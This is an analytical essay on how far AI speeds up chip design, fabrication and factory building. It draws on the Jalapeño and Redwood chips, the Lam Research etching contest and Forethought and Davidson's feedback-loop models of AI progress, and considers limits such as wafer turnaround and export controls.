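OpenAI also attributes the short schedule to Broadcom's expertise and to close cooperation between the chip's designers and the people who write its software. Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic across customers' chips. Futurum Group points to the packaging methods that Broadcom had spent a decade developing, largely for Google's chips. Shan and colleagues also mention a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very good team. Nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, so AI's share of the time saved is unknown.

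Other companies have had AI design tools for several years without an obvious effect on their schedules. The design software companies Cadence and Synopsys announced in 2023 and 2024 that customers had completed hundreds of chips with AI-enhanced versions of their tools. Yet most of the projects in Siemens' 2026 survey were running late. The early tools only optimised particular stages, such as the placement of circuits, while engineers still ran each program and decided what to try next. Companies may also have used the time saved to design more complicated chips.

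Developing Jalapeño quickly does not seem to have made it a poor chip. It uses N3P, a version of TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, and Shan and colleagues note that Nvidia's Rubin uses the same process. In their comparison, Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Rubin and about as much per dollar, although the software for both chips was still immature. Designers found large gains without a new process generation, as they had with Nvidia's chips of 2016 to 2018.

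### Which months AI shortened

The table divides the project into stages. The date of the first circuit code comes from counting back nine months from tape-out, and everything after November 2026 is planned.

| Stage | Dates | Length in months | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and architecture | mid-2024 to early 2025 | about 7 | No sign of it |
| First circuit code to tape-out | early 2025 to November 2025 | 9 | Yes |
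| Manufacture of the first samples | November 2025 to about May 2026 | about 6 | No sign of it |
| Testing, software and production checks | about May to the end of 2026 | about 7 | Yes for software |
| Build-up of volume production | 2027 | about 12 | No sign of it |

Shan and colleagues wrote in late August that OpenAI had been working with actual chips for three months. The chips would therefore have arrived in late May, about 26 weeks after tape-out, which is within the usual 23 to 32 weeks for manufacturing. But according to OpenAI's own timeline, its coding agent, Codex, was running on the chip in early 2026. If that is right, the first samples came back unusually fast, perhaps because TSMC gave them priority.

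After the chips arrived, AI shortened the software work. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the team used Codex to get three AI models that were not in the plan running well within two months. For some parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Engineers had also built a simulator that predicts the chip's performance to within 5%, so they could test some software without real hardware.

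Even so, the period after tape-out was no shorter than usual. Nvidia's Rubin taped out as a whole package, including memory, one month before OpenAI's Jalapeño did, and the first Rubin systems shipped in August 2026, 10 months after tape-out. OpenAI plans to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of the year, 13 months after tape-out. Nvidia has much more practice at this stage, which may outweigh any help OpenAI got from AI.

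Suppose the same team would have needed 24 months to get from hiring to tape-out without AI, instead of 16. It would then have reached first deployment after about 37 months instead of 29. AI would have shortened the design time by a third and the whole project by a little over a fifth. Even if the design had taken no time, OpenAI would still have waited 13 months between tape-out and first deployment.

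The wait also repeats with each revision. By late August, a new version of Jalapeño with about 25% better performance per watt was already in the factory. AI can help engineers find such improvements within days, but they can't use the improvements until new wafers are made.

Shan and colleagues expect production to build up slowly during 2027, with most of the output near the end of the year. By then, supplies and money may be what limits production. *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, travelled to South Korea and Taiwan to discuss memory and manufacturing with suppliers. It cites a forecast that the average price of high-bandwidth memory will rise by 121% in 2027. CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* reported on 1 December that OpenAI was discussing a data centre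 with room for about 300 megawatts of the chips, and that its prospective landlord was still trying to borrow the billions of dollars needed to build it out.

### A design in two weeks

Architect Labs, a start-up, has automated much more of the design process. Its paper *Redwood* (2026) describes how two human architects wrote the specification for an AI accelerator and an AI system then produced everything else in less than two weeks, including the circuit code, tests, software, and mathematical proofs that parts of the design were correct. The architects had a new working version within 48 hours of changing the specification, according to another Russian report, *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*.

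Redwood exists only on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Designers can test circuits on one without waiting for a factory, but the circuits run more slowly than they would in dedicated silicon. Redwood runs at 250 megahertz and produces 12.1 tokens (pieces of words) a second with a small language model, compared with 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Architect Labs projects that a version made with Samsung's 8-nanometre process would produce 49 tokens a second and do 3.4 times as much work per watt as the Jetson.

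The two weeks can't fairly be compared with Jalapeño's nine months, because Architect Labs hasn't yet turned the circuit code into a physical layout and Redwood is meant for small devices rather than data centres. The result is still impressive because nobody found errors in the first version that the AI system moved from simulation to the FPGA, whereas most human teams fail to get their first silicon right.

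Architect Labs now plans to have TSMC manufacture the chip, and the two-week design will do little to shorten the rest of the schedule. If Redwood had taped out in early December 2026, finished samples would normally arrive between May and July 2027. R&D World reports that Nvidia intends to release the Jetson's successor in the first half of 2027, with twice the inference performance of the current upgraded model. Redwood could therefore lose its projected lead during manufacturing.

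### AlphaChip and the case that design is the bottleneck

Google has used AI for a narrower design task since well before Jalapeño. Its AlphaChip system decides where to place large blocks of circuits on a chip, a task called floorplanning. It learns by placing blocks, receiving a score for the layout and trying again. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip for three generations of TPUs. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* says it was four generations and that AlphaChip cut floorplanning from months to hours.

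Other researchers dispute how good AlphaChip's layouts are. In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, including the chip layout specialist Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method and compared it with alternatives. Human experts, commercial software and an old search technique called simulated annealing often matched or beat it. AlphaChip's developers replied that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on other chips, as Google does, and had given it far less computing power. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip suggests that it works well enough for Google, but not that it beats the best alternative. The saving of months is also doubtful, because it depends on whether AlphaChip is compared with placing blocks by hand or with good software.

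Two of AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025. They argue that chip design has become the critical bottleneck for AI progress because it usually takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* summarises their pitch as cutting design from years to weeks, so that AI designs better chips, which then train better AI. By January 2026 the company had raised $335 million with fewer than ten employees.

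They are partly right. If a two-year design took three weeks and the year from tape-out to sale stayed the same, a new chip would go on sale after about 13 months instead of 36. Designers could also work from much more recent information about what AI models require. And if design were cheap, companies could afford chips for specialised uses, where earlier designers found their biggest gains.

A few large companies already use most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, and new chip designs would compete for both. Slow design therefore probably limits the quality of AI chips more than the number companies can get.

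### An etching contest between engineers and algorithms

The most careful test of AI in fabrication comes from Lam Research, which makes the machines that etch chips. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between engineers and algorithms to develop one manufacturing step at the lowest cost. The task was to use plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide. Contestants could adjust 11 settings, such as pressure, temperature and gas flow, and the hole had to meet six requirements.

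Kanarik and colleagues ran the contest on a simulator calibrated with real data, because natural variation between wafers and machines would have made real results hard to compare. Players paid $1,000 for each recipe they tried and another $1,000 for each batch, based on actual costs. In 35,000 random trials, only 0.003% of recipes met the target.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They usually tried four recipes at a time and changed only one or two settings, so they could tell what each change did. All of them progressed quickly at first, then slowed because fixing one measurement tended to spoil another. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress. The best of them met the target for $105,000, enough for 84 recipes in batches of four.

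The algorithms were three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model of the results and uses it to choose the next trial. They contained no information about plasma. Each began with 32 random recipes and then tried one at a time, and Kanarik and colleagues ran each version 100 times. Only 13 of the 300 attempts cost less than the best engineer's. When they let one unsuccessful attempt continue, it reached the target at a total cost of $739,000.

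The best results came when the expert did the early work, narrowed the range of each setting, and then handed his data to an algorithm, which finished the job without him. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost fell to $52,000. An earlier handover left the algorithm with too little information, while a later one wasted money because by then the algorithm chose better recipes than the expert did.

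The expert contributed mainly by knowing which ranges to search. Within the ranges he chose, 0.27% of random recipes met the target, 90 times the rate in the full range. Current language models are trained on a great deal of published plasma chemistry and might be able to supply some of this knowledge. Kanarik and colleagues had already suggested a similar approach, building prior knowledge into the algorithms.

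The contest measured cost instead of time, which limits what it shows about pace. With $20,000, an engineer who tries four recipes at a time can run four batches, while an algorithm that tries one at a time can run ten. The algorithm may need fewer recipes, but it requires more than twice as many waits for results. Halving the cost could therefore leave the time unchanged or even lengthen it, unless the algorithm can also propose several recipes at once.

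The saving is also small next to the cost of developing a process generation. If engineers saved $53,000 once on each of 500 plasma steps in a new process, they would save $26.5 million, about 4 to 7% of the $360 million to $600 million that development typically costs. Engineers often have to redevelop a step when another part of the process changes, so the real saving could be several times larger. But the contest covered a single step in isolation, and many of the worst problems in a new process come from interactions between steps.

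Kanarik told Semiconductor Engineering, for *Balancing AI And Engineering Expertise In The Fab*, that Lam has since begun applying the method to real wafers. She said it still saves money if the handover comes a little too early or too late, which matters because nobody knows the best moment in advance. She and her colleagues also expected resistance from process engineers, who would have to accept recipes they could not explain and not intervene when an algorithm made what looked like a bad move.

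### Masks, faults and drifting machines

Computers have greatly sped up one step between tape-out and the first wafer, which is calculating the pattern on the photomask. Light spreads as it passes through the mask, so engineers have to calculate a distorted pattern that will print as the intended one. In March 2024, Nvidia announced that TSMC was putting Nvidia's software for this calculation into production. Moving the work from ordinary processors to graphics chips had made it 45 to 60 times as fast, and AI methods could roughly double the speed again. In an earlier example from Nvidia, a mask that had taken two weeks to calculate could be ready overnight.

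Most of that gain came from faster computers rather than AI, which supports the argument Jed, the former Intel engineer, made in 2008 that computing power was holding chipmakers back. But it also shows the limit of his argument, because the wafers still take months to make even though the calculation can now take a day instead of two weeks.

Finding the causes of defects offers more scope for reasoning. Semiconductor Engineering describes a case at Tokyo Electron, which makes wafer-cleaning machines. Watermarks were appearing in a ring on wafers, with the centre and edge left clean. The engineers suspected that the alcohol used for drying was absorbing moisture from the air. They modelled a single droplet with two equations and found that it took up water within a fraction of a second. The air at the centre was too dry for this to matter, and the liquid at the edge evaporated too quickly,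 so marks could form only in the ring between. They solved the problem by changing the airflow.

People did this work with ordinary simulation software, but AI might speed up this kind of thinking. The engineers still needed an electron microscope to confirm that the spots were watermarks, and a real machine to change the airflow in.

Other projects aim to use AI to catch problems before they ruin wafers. USC Viterbi's *How an innovative California DREAMS collaboration uses big data to reduce failures* (2024) describes a plan to search data from university chipmaking machines for subtle early signs of faults. *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes* proposes a system that would detect when the coating of wafers slowly drifts out of tolerance and correct the settings automatically. Both would help mainly by reducing wasted runs.

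### Why process generations remain untested

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip provides no evidence about whether AI speeds up process development, because TSMC already had the manufacturing process before OpenAI's engineers started work. Even the 2-nanometre generation provides little evidence, since more than half of its test memory chips already worked in April 2023, before AI models could do much engineering.

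TSMC's A14 and Intel's 14A, due in 2028 and 2029, will be more informative because engineers will have had capable AI for much of the development. An earlier launch would be weak evidence of AI's effect, since launch dates also depend on customers and equipment. The yield of test memories would be a better measure. TSMC took 25 months to raise this yield from over 50% to over 90% at 2 nanometres. If AI greatly reduces the number of wafer runs engineers need, the same improvement should take much less time at A14, even though the process is harder.

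Supply-chain sources say that OpenAI is considering TSMC's A16 process for the second generation of its chip, which HotHardware reports is due in 2028. A16 has already slipped to 2027. If OpenAI chooses it, the chip would have to wait until A16 is ready, however quickly AI could finish the design.

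## How fast an AI could improve its own hardware

Nobody has yet measured how much AI shortens process development, so estimates of how fast an AI could improve its own hardware have to come from models. The most developed models are by Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI. They divide the problem into three feedback loops, which take very different lengths of time.

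### Three feedback loops

In the software loop, AI systems improve training methods, data and other software, which makes the next AI systems better. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, along with the mines and suppliers they depend on.

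Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates how long each loop takes and how far it could go. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the chance that progress accelerates once AI does all the work in a loop.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
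| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | about 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to make the chips | about 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | years to build factories | about 80% | about 100,000-fold with energy collected on Earth |

Davidson and his co-authors put the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three loops. They call these numbers very rough, and the estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

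"Accelerates" means that each doubling takes less time than the one before, which happens when r, the returns to research, is above 1. Each doubling of output takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. But once AI does the research, the amount of research done each month also doubles. The length of each doubling, as a share of the one before, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1.2, the estimate for software, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before. If r is 4, the estimate for chip technology, each takes 59% as long. If r is 0.8, each takes 19% longer, so progress slows.

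Chip production is the feedback loop with the best chance of accelerating, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, and any improvement in the robots adds to that growth. It also has the longest delay, so it could accelerate and still be slow for years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the loops outside software may take five to 20 years instead of a few months. The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar ranking in their review of growth models. They find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research alone might not.

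### How far away the physical limits are

The heat that computing must give off limits chip technology. When a computer erases a bit, two possible earlier states become one, and the laws of thermodynamics require the computer to release a minimum amount of heat. This minimum, called Landauer's limit after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

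Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates the limit on energy efficiency set by the energy needed to erase bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which the essay rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve by a factor of roughly 3 million. Reversible computing, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards and so avoids most erasures, could in principle exceed this limit.

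Today's kind of chip will run out of room for improvement much sooner. Forethought uses an estimate of about a 200-fold remaining gain in energy efficiency. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. At the recent rate of about 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take almost 16 years. If AI made progress ten times as fast, it would take about a year and a half, and designers would then depend on new fabrication, because further gains would need a kind of chip that no factory makes yet.

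### Is chip research only thinking?

Forethought defines chip technology as cognitive work and calls it "virtual", like software. But it also says that hardware research experiments have to take place in the physical world, which it gives as a reason AI will take longer to automate them. The chip technology loop combines chip design, which is largely thinking, with process development, where much of the time is spent waiting for wafers. An appendix separates the two. Factories can often start on a new chip design without delay, whereas ASML has to build and install its improved machines before they can print anything.

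Davidson and his co-authors make three adjustments to the historical r of about 5, which counts all spending on hardware research. Assuming that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, they reduce r to about 3. They then raise it to about 6, because better chips also let companies train more capable models, which do more research with each operation. Finally, they lower it to about 4, close to the historical value, because the easiest improvements come first.

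Davidson had used a milder correction in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. He put r at 5.2 for the price-performance of graphics chips and attributed 30% of the research to physical equipment. The loop accelerates if r times the remaining 70% is above 1, and on these figures it is about 3.6. The 30% comes from data on research in general rather than on chips.

The next table applies the 60% figure to several measures of past progress. The last column shows how much of the research would have to be thinking for the loop to accelerate, without accounting for more capable models.

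| Measure of progress | r, all inputs | r, thinking only (60%) | Share of thinking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of graphics chips, 2006–2022 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 19% |
| Price-performance of all chips, 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 23% |
| Transistor counts, set against research by TSMC and equipment makers | 3.3 | 2.0 | 30% |
| Density of the latest process generations | at most 1.3 | at most 0.8 | at least 77% |

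For price-performance, the conclusion survives the correction easily. For density it fails, and density is the measure that depends most on fabrication engineering.

A more serious difficulty is that multiplying r by a share assumes engineers can replace experiments with thought indefinitely. Davidson's 2023 formula for research is

I = K^α × C^(1−α)

where K is physical equipment, C is thinking done by AI and α is the share of equipment. With an α of 0.4 and no new equipment, a thousand times as much thinking gives 63 times as much research, and there is no upper limit. That is hard to believe of process development, where engineers have to wait for wafers.

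Economists have a more general formula for inputs that replace each other badly:

I = (αK^ρ + (1−α)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The lower ρ is, the harder it is to replace one input with the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Davidson's simple formula. When ρ = −1 and K is fixed at 1, it has the same form as Amdahl's law, which describes a project in which only some of the work speeds up. The figures below assume that α is 0.4 and equipment is constant.

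| Increase in thinking | Research if ρ = 0 | Research if ρ = −0.5 | Research if ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.0 times | 2.9 times | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 63 times | 5.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |

This assumption matters far more than whether thinking makes up 60% or 70% of research. If ρ is clearly below zero, then once thinking is abundant, chip research can grow only as fast as the stock of test equipment, whatever r was in the past. Davidson's report contains a version of the model with such bottlenecks, and in the report's model of the whole economy, unlimited thinking raises output only about fourfold until technology improves or people build more equipment.

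Nobody has estimated ρ for chipmaking. It is probably higher for chip design than for process development, because designers can often run a simulation instead of making a test chip. Some substitution seems possible in process development too, since a good combination of expert and algorithm halved the cost of the trials in the etching contest at Lam Research.

### What the takeoff models assume about chips

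In 2023, Davidson modelled how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of it. He estimated about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

In this model, increased spending alone speeds up hardware progress slowly. Davidson guessed that once the world took AI seriously, spending on hardware research would grow by 17% a year, and price-performance would eventually double about every nine months. But r applies to all the research done so far, and that total grows slowly even after the yearly budget starts to rise, so reaching the faster pace would take more than ten years.

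The number of AI researchers could grow much faster than research funding or the supply of graduates. In one of Davidson's examples, the next doubling of price-performance needs a million researcher-years and companies can run 2 million AI researchers, so it takes six months. That pace is conceivable for chip design but not for a new manufacturing process, because one complete 2-nanometre test run and its analysis take about 150 days, which leaves time to learn from only one full run. Davidson adds that limited equipment could slow this doubling, and that the time needed to make enough new chips would hold back any runaway growth in hardware.

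*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that includes the rest of the economy. In this model, research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That finding gives little reason to expect faster process development, because having a robot take over a 120-day wafer run doesn't shorten it.

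Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on the time it takes to go round a feedback loop once, which he calls the generation time. Growth can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly. Shrinking in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of the round, is too slow. If no round can be shorter than some minimum, growth may become extremely fast but is finite at every date, no matter how much each round adds.

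Ord traces the runaway version of Moore's law to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985, long before Yudkowsky's thought experiment. Both scenarios require generation times to approach zero, which Ord finds very unlikely. His examples of generation times range from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the program directing its own work, to decades, for a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up until delays reach their minimum, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

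By a rough calculation, chips might reach that minimum in about five years, after a 16-fold improvement in price-performance. Price-performance has doubled about every 30 months since the early 2010s. Suppose AI takes over all the research at that pace, r is 4, and new chips quickly replace old ones. The next four doublings would then take 30, 18, 11 and 6 months. The fourth would take about 27 weeks, and a single pass through manufacturing takes 23 to 32, so manufacturing time would become the limit. If each later pass still doubled price-performance, it would rise about fourfold a year, compared with 1.3-fold since the early 2010s. With a larger AI workforce at the start, progress would reach this limit sooner, but the fourfold rate would stay the same.

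### Better designs on existing processes

The three kinds of hardware improvement face different limits. Faster thinking helps most with designing better chips for an existing fabrication process, as OpenAI's Jalapeño chip has begun to show. Even then, about a year still passes between tape-out and the first sales.

After that, new chips have to outnumber old ones. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so chips from the past 12 months make up around 60% of all AI computing power ever sold. If every chip sold from now on had twice the computing power, the total a year later would be 1.6 times what it would otherwise be.

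Designers may also run out of improvements to make. AI might find more than the tenfold gain in efficiency that Dally expected in 2024, but if the set of possible improvements is fixed, a team that thinks a thousand times as fast will exhaust it sooner and then need more transistors to make further progress.

### A process generation that takes 24 months

Suppose a new process generation takes 24 months to develop, and that thinking and physical trials alternate. If thinking takes 6 of those months, an AI that thought infinitely fast would still need 18 months for trials, so development would be 24/18, or about 1.33, times as fast. If thinking takes 18 months, only 6 months of trials would remain, and development would be 4 times as fast.

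Better thinking could also make some trials unnecessary. If it halves the number of trials, the time they take falls from 18 months to 9 and the speed-up rises from 1.33 to 2.67. In the other case, the time falls from 6 months to 3 and the speed-up rises from 4 to 8.

| Months of thought out of 24 | Speed-up with the same trials | Speed-up with half the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3 |
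| 18 | 4 | 8 |

The first two rows are the realistic ones. At the cycle times of the FinFET era, thinking would take up about 8 of the 24 months, and at those of a 2-nanometre process, about 5. Thinking would take up 18 months only if the work were divided very differently.

Spending more money could speed up hardware development more than further gains in thinking speed. If a company paid for enough spare capacity to cut fabrication runs from 120 days to the 50 that Rapidus promises, 18 months of trials would take 7.5 months. If thinking were also instant, development would be 3.2 times as fast, or 6.4 times as fast with half as many trials.

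Even a large speed-up would have a modest effect at first, because each new process generation now brings only a small improvement. If a generation arrived every year instead of about every three, its 25 to 30% cut in power would raise energy efficiency by 33 to 43% a year. AI chips now gain about that much from all sources combined, so total progress would be perhaps twice as fast as today. This assumes that the machines for the new process already exist. When they don't, as with extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the wait can be much longer than 24 months.

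### More factories

Faster thinking helps least with construction. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there four and a half years later, at the end of 2024. Intel expected Fab 42, one of its Arizona factories, to take 10.5 million hours of work, or about 5,000 people working full-time for a year, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Intel then stopped work in January 2014 after spending about $1 billion, a delay that had more to do with the company's decisions than with how fast people could build.

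Each leading factory also needs ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. ASML sold 53 of them in 2023 and 44 in 2024. The fall suggests that orders limited sales in 2024 and that ASML could make more. But to make many more, ASML would need more of everything its suppliers provide, and the suppliers would need new buildings, machines and trained staff.

The wait for new hardware may lengthen as a company's stock of computing power grows. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in that stock adds a year between the decision to invest and the finished installation. On that assumption, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as current trends would suggest. The assumption is reasonable because small orders can use spare capacity, while very large ones need new factories and power stations.

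Companies have expanded AI computing quickly partly by buying up existing capacity, and little of that is left. But factories could still get more chips from the machines they have. If engineers halved a defect rate of 0.1 per square centimetre, the same wafers would yield about 50% more working chips of the largest size. An AI that was good at tracing faults could therefore increase supply well before a new factory was finished.

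Robots might eventually shorten construction too, and Forethought's chip production loop depends on them. But if a set of factories and robots took four years to build a copy of itself, output would at first double only every four years. The computing power of AI chips sold is now doubling about every nine months.

### Software that needs no new chips

The most promising way around these limits is to improve training methods rather than hardware. A better method can run on chips that companies already own, and a tenfold gain in efficiency is equivalent to two and a half years of growth in chip sales.

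Forethought's estimate of a trillionfold improvement starts from the human brain, which Forethought assumes performs about 10²⁴ operations while a person grows up and learns. Before GPT-6 existed, Forethought guessed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations, or 100,000 times as many. Because brains are not perfect learners, better data and methods might bring a further improvement of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times. The combined range runs from a billion to a thousand trillion, with a trillion as the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If the first AI as capable as a top human needed only 10²⁷ operations, the remaining room for improvement would be a hundred times smaller. Even so, the low end of the range would matter more than anything chip designers could achieve in the same time.

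Whether AI could get there quickly is much less certain. Estimates of r for software include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and his co-authors cite an overall estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, the tenth doubling would take about a third as long as the first, and at 0.8 almost five times as long. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think the gains could well outrun diminishing returns, but their plausible range, 0.5 to 2, also includes both speedup and slowdown.

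Software research also depends on hardware, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists computing power for experiments among the things that could slow software progress, along with data and tasks that are hard to automate. Chip research has the same problem when the amount of thinking grows without more equipment. The problem is milder in software because researchers can try many ideas on small models, and post-training changes can take as little as a day to test.

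Efficiency may also be the wrong measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard growth model adds up research ability, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper replaces this with a model in which AI takes over research task by task. In that model, making existing AI cheaper helps only until the tasks it can't do become the bottleneck, after which further progress requires more capable AI. Ord similarly worries that even unlimited computing power might not be enough to train an AI well in subjects where answers can't be graded automatically.

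Forethought describes three scenarios. Software progress might not accelerate, in which case AI progress would be limited by chips and factories. Software might improve about a thousandfold and then stall, slowing AI progress until hardware caught up. Or it might improve a millionfold or more within months, producing AI that would find ways to shorten the delays in chipmaking. Fabrication would strongly influence the pace in the first two scenarios. In the third, AI would become far more capable before its hardware changed much, and nobody can say with confidence how long such an AI would need to build a better factory.

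### Molecular manufacturing

The other proposal is to bypass chip factories. Molecular manufacturing, which the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in the 1980s, would use molecular machines to assemble products, including copies of themselves, from individual molecules. Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to take this route.

Living things show that part of this is possible. Forethought notes that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in days. Cells also achieve the kind of reliability that chipmakers struggle for, and they don't need a clean room. They make roughly one error per billion letters or fewer when copying DNA, because they check and repair the copy. Experiments are also quicker than in a chip factory, since a laboratory can make and test a new protein in days or weeks and can test thousands at once. An AI limited by a lack of physical trials would therefore get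 far more of them by working with biology.

But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, as Forethought admits, and nerve cells are much slower than transistors. Nobody has built molecular machines that can make fast, general-purpose computing hardware, or published a design complete enough for others to try. Even the gate-all-around transistor took 32 years to go from a first working version to volume production, and molecular manufacturing has no working version yet. Better thinking could shorten the search a great deal, but there is no record of past progress from which to estimate r or the number of experiments needed, so any forecast that depends on molecular manufacturing is mostly a guess.

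### Factories as a place to slow progress

Branwen argues in *Slowing Moore's Law* that if fabrication limits progress, governments know where to intervene. Research is spread over many people and places, but chip factories are few, enormous and extremely expensive. He argues that if the factories disappeared while research went on, the knowledge would be "sterile". He cites a count of 20 companies that could manufacture at 130 nanometres and only five at 20 to 22 nanometres. He expects this concentration to last because large factories improve faster with experience and produce more cheaply, so regulation would not drive production into small workshops.

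Branwen mainly wanted to delay brain emulation, the copying of human minds into software, which he expected to need more computing power than AI built from scratch. He doesn't claim to have shown that governments should delay it, and he warns that slower economic growth also causes deaths. Since then the industry has become even more concentrated. AI built from scratch has also turned out to need a lot of computing power, so the argument now applies to it too.

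The export controls on China are a partial test of Branwen's claim that a few governments can control access to the newest processes. They have kept extreme-ultraviolet machines out of Chinese factories for years, which supports the claim. But they have also led China to build its own prototype, so the effect may be a delay of a decade or two rather than a permanent block. The controls were never meant to slow the leading companies. Slowing them would require at least the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to agree and to give up some income.

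Restricting new factories also doesn't affect chips already in data centres. If software can improve a thousandfold on existing hardware, a government that restricts new factories may act too late. Ord suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially how long they take to train each new model. Officials could then see whether the software loop was getting shorter, which they can't learn by watching factories.
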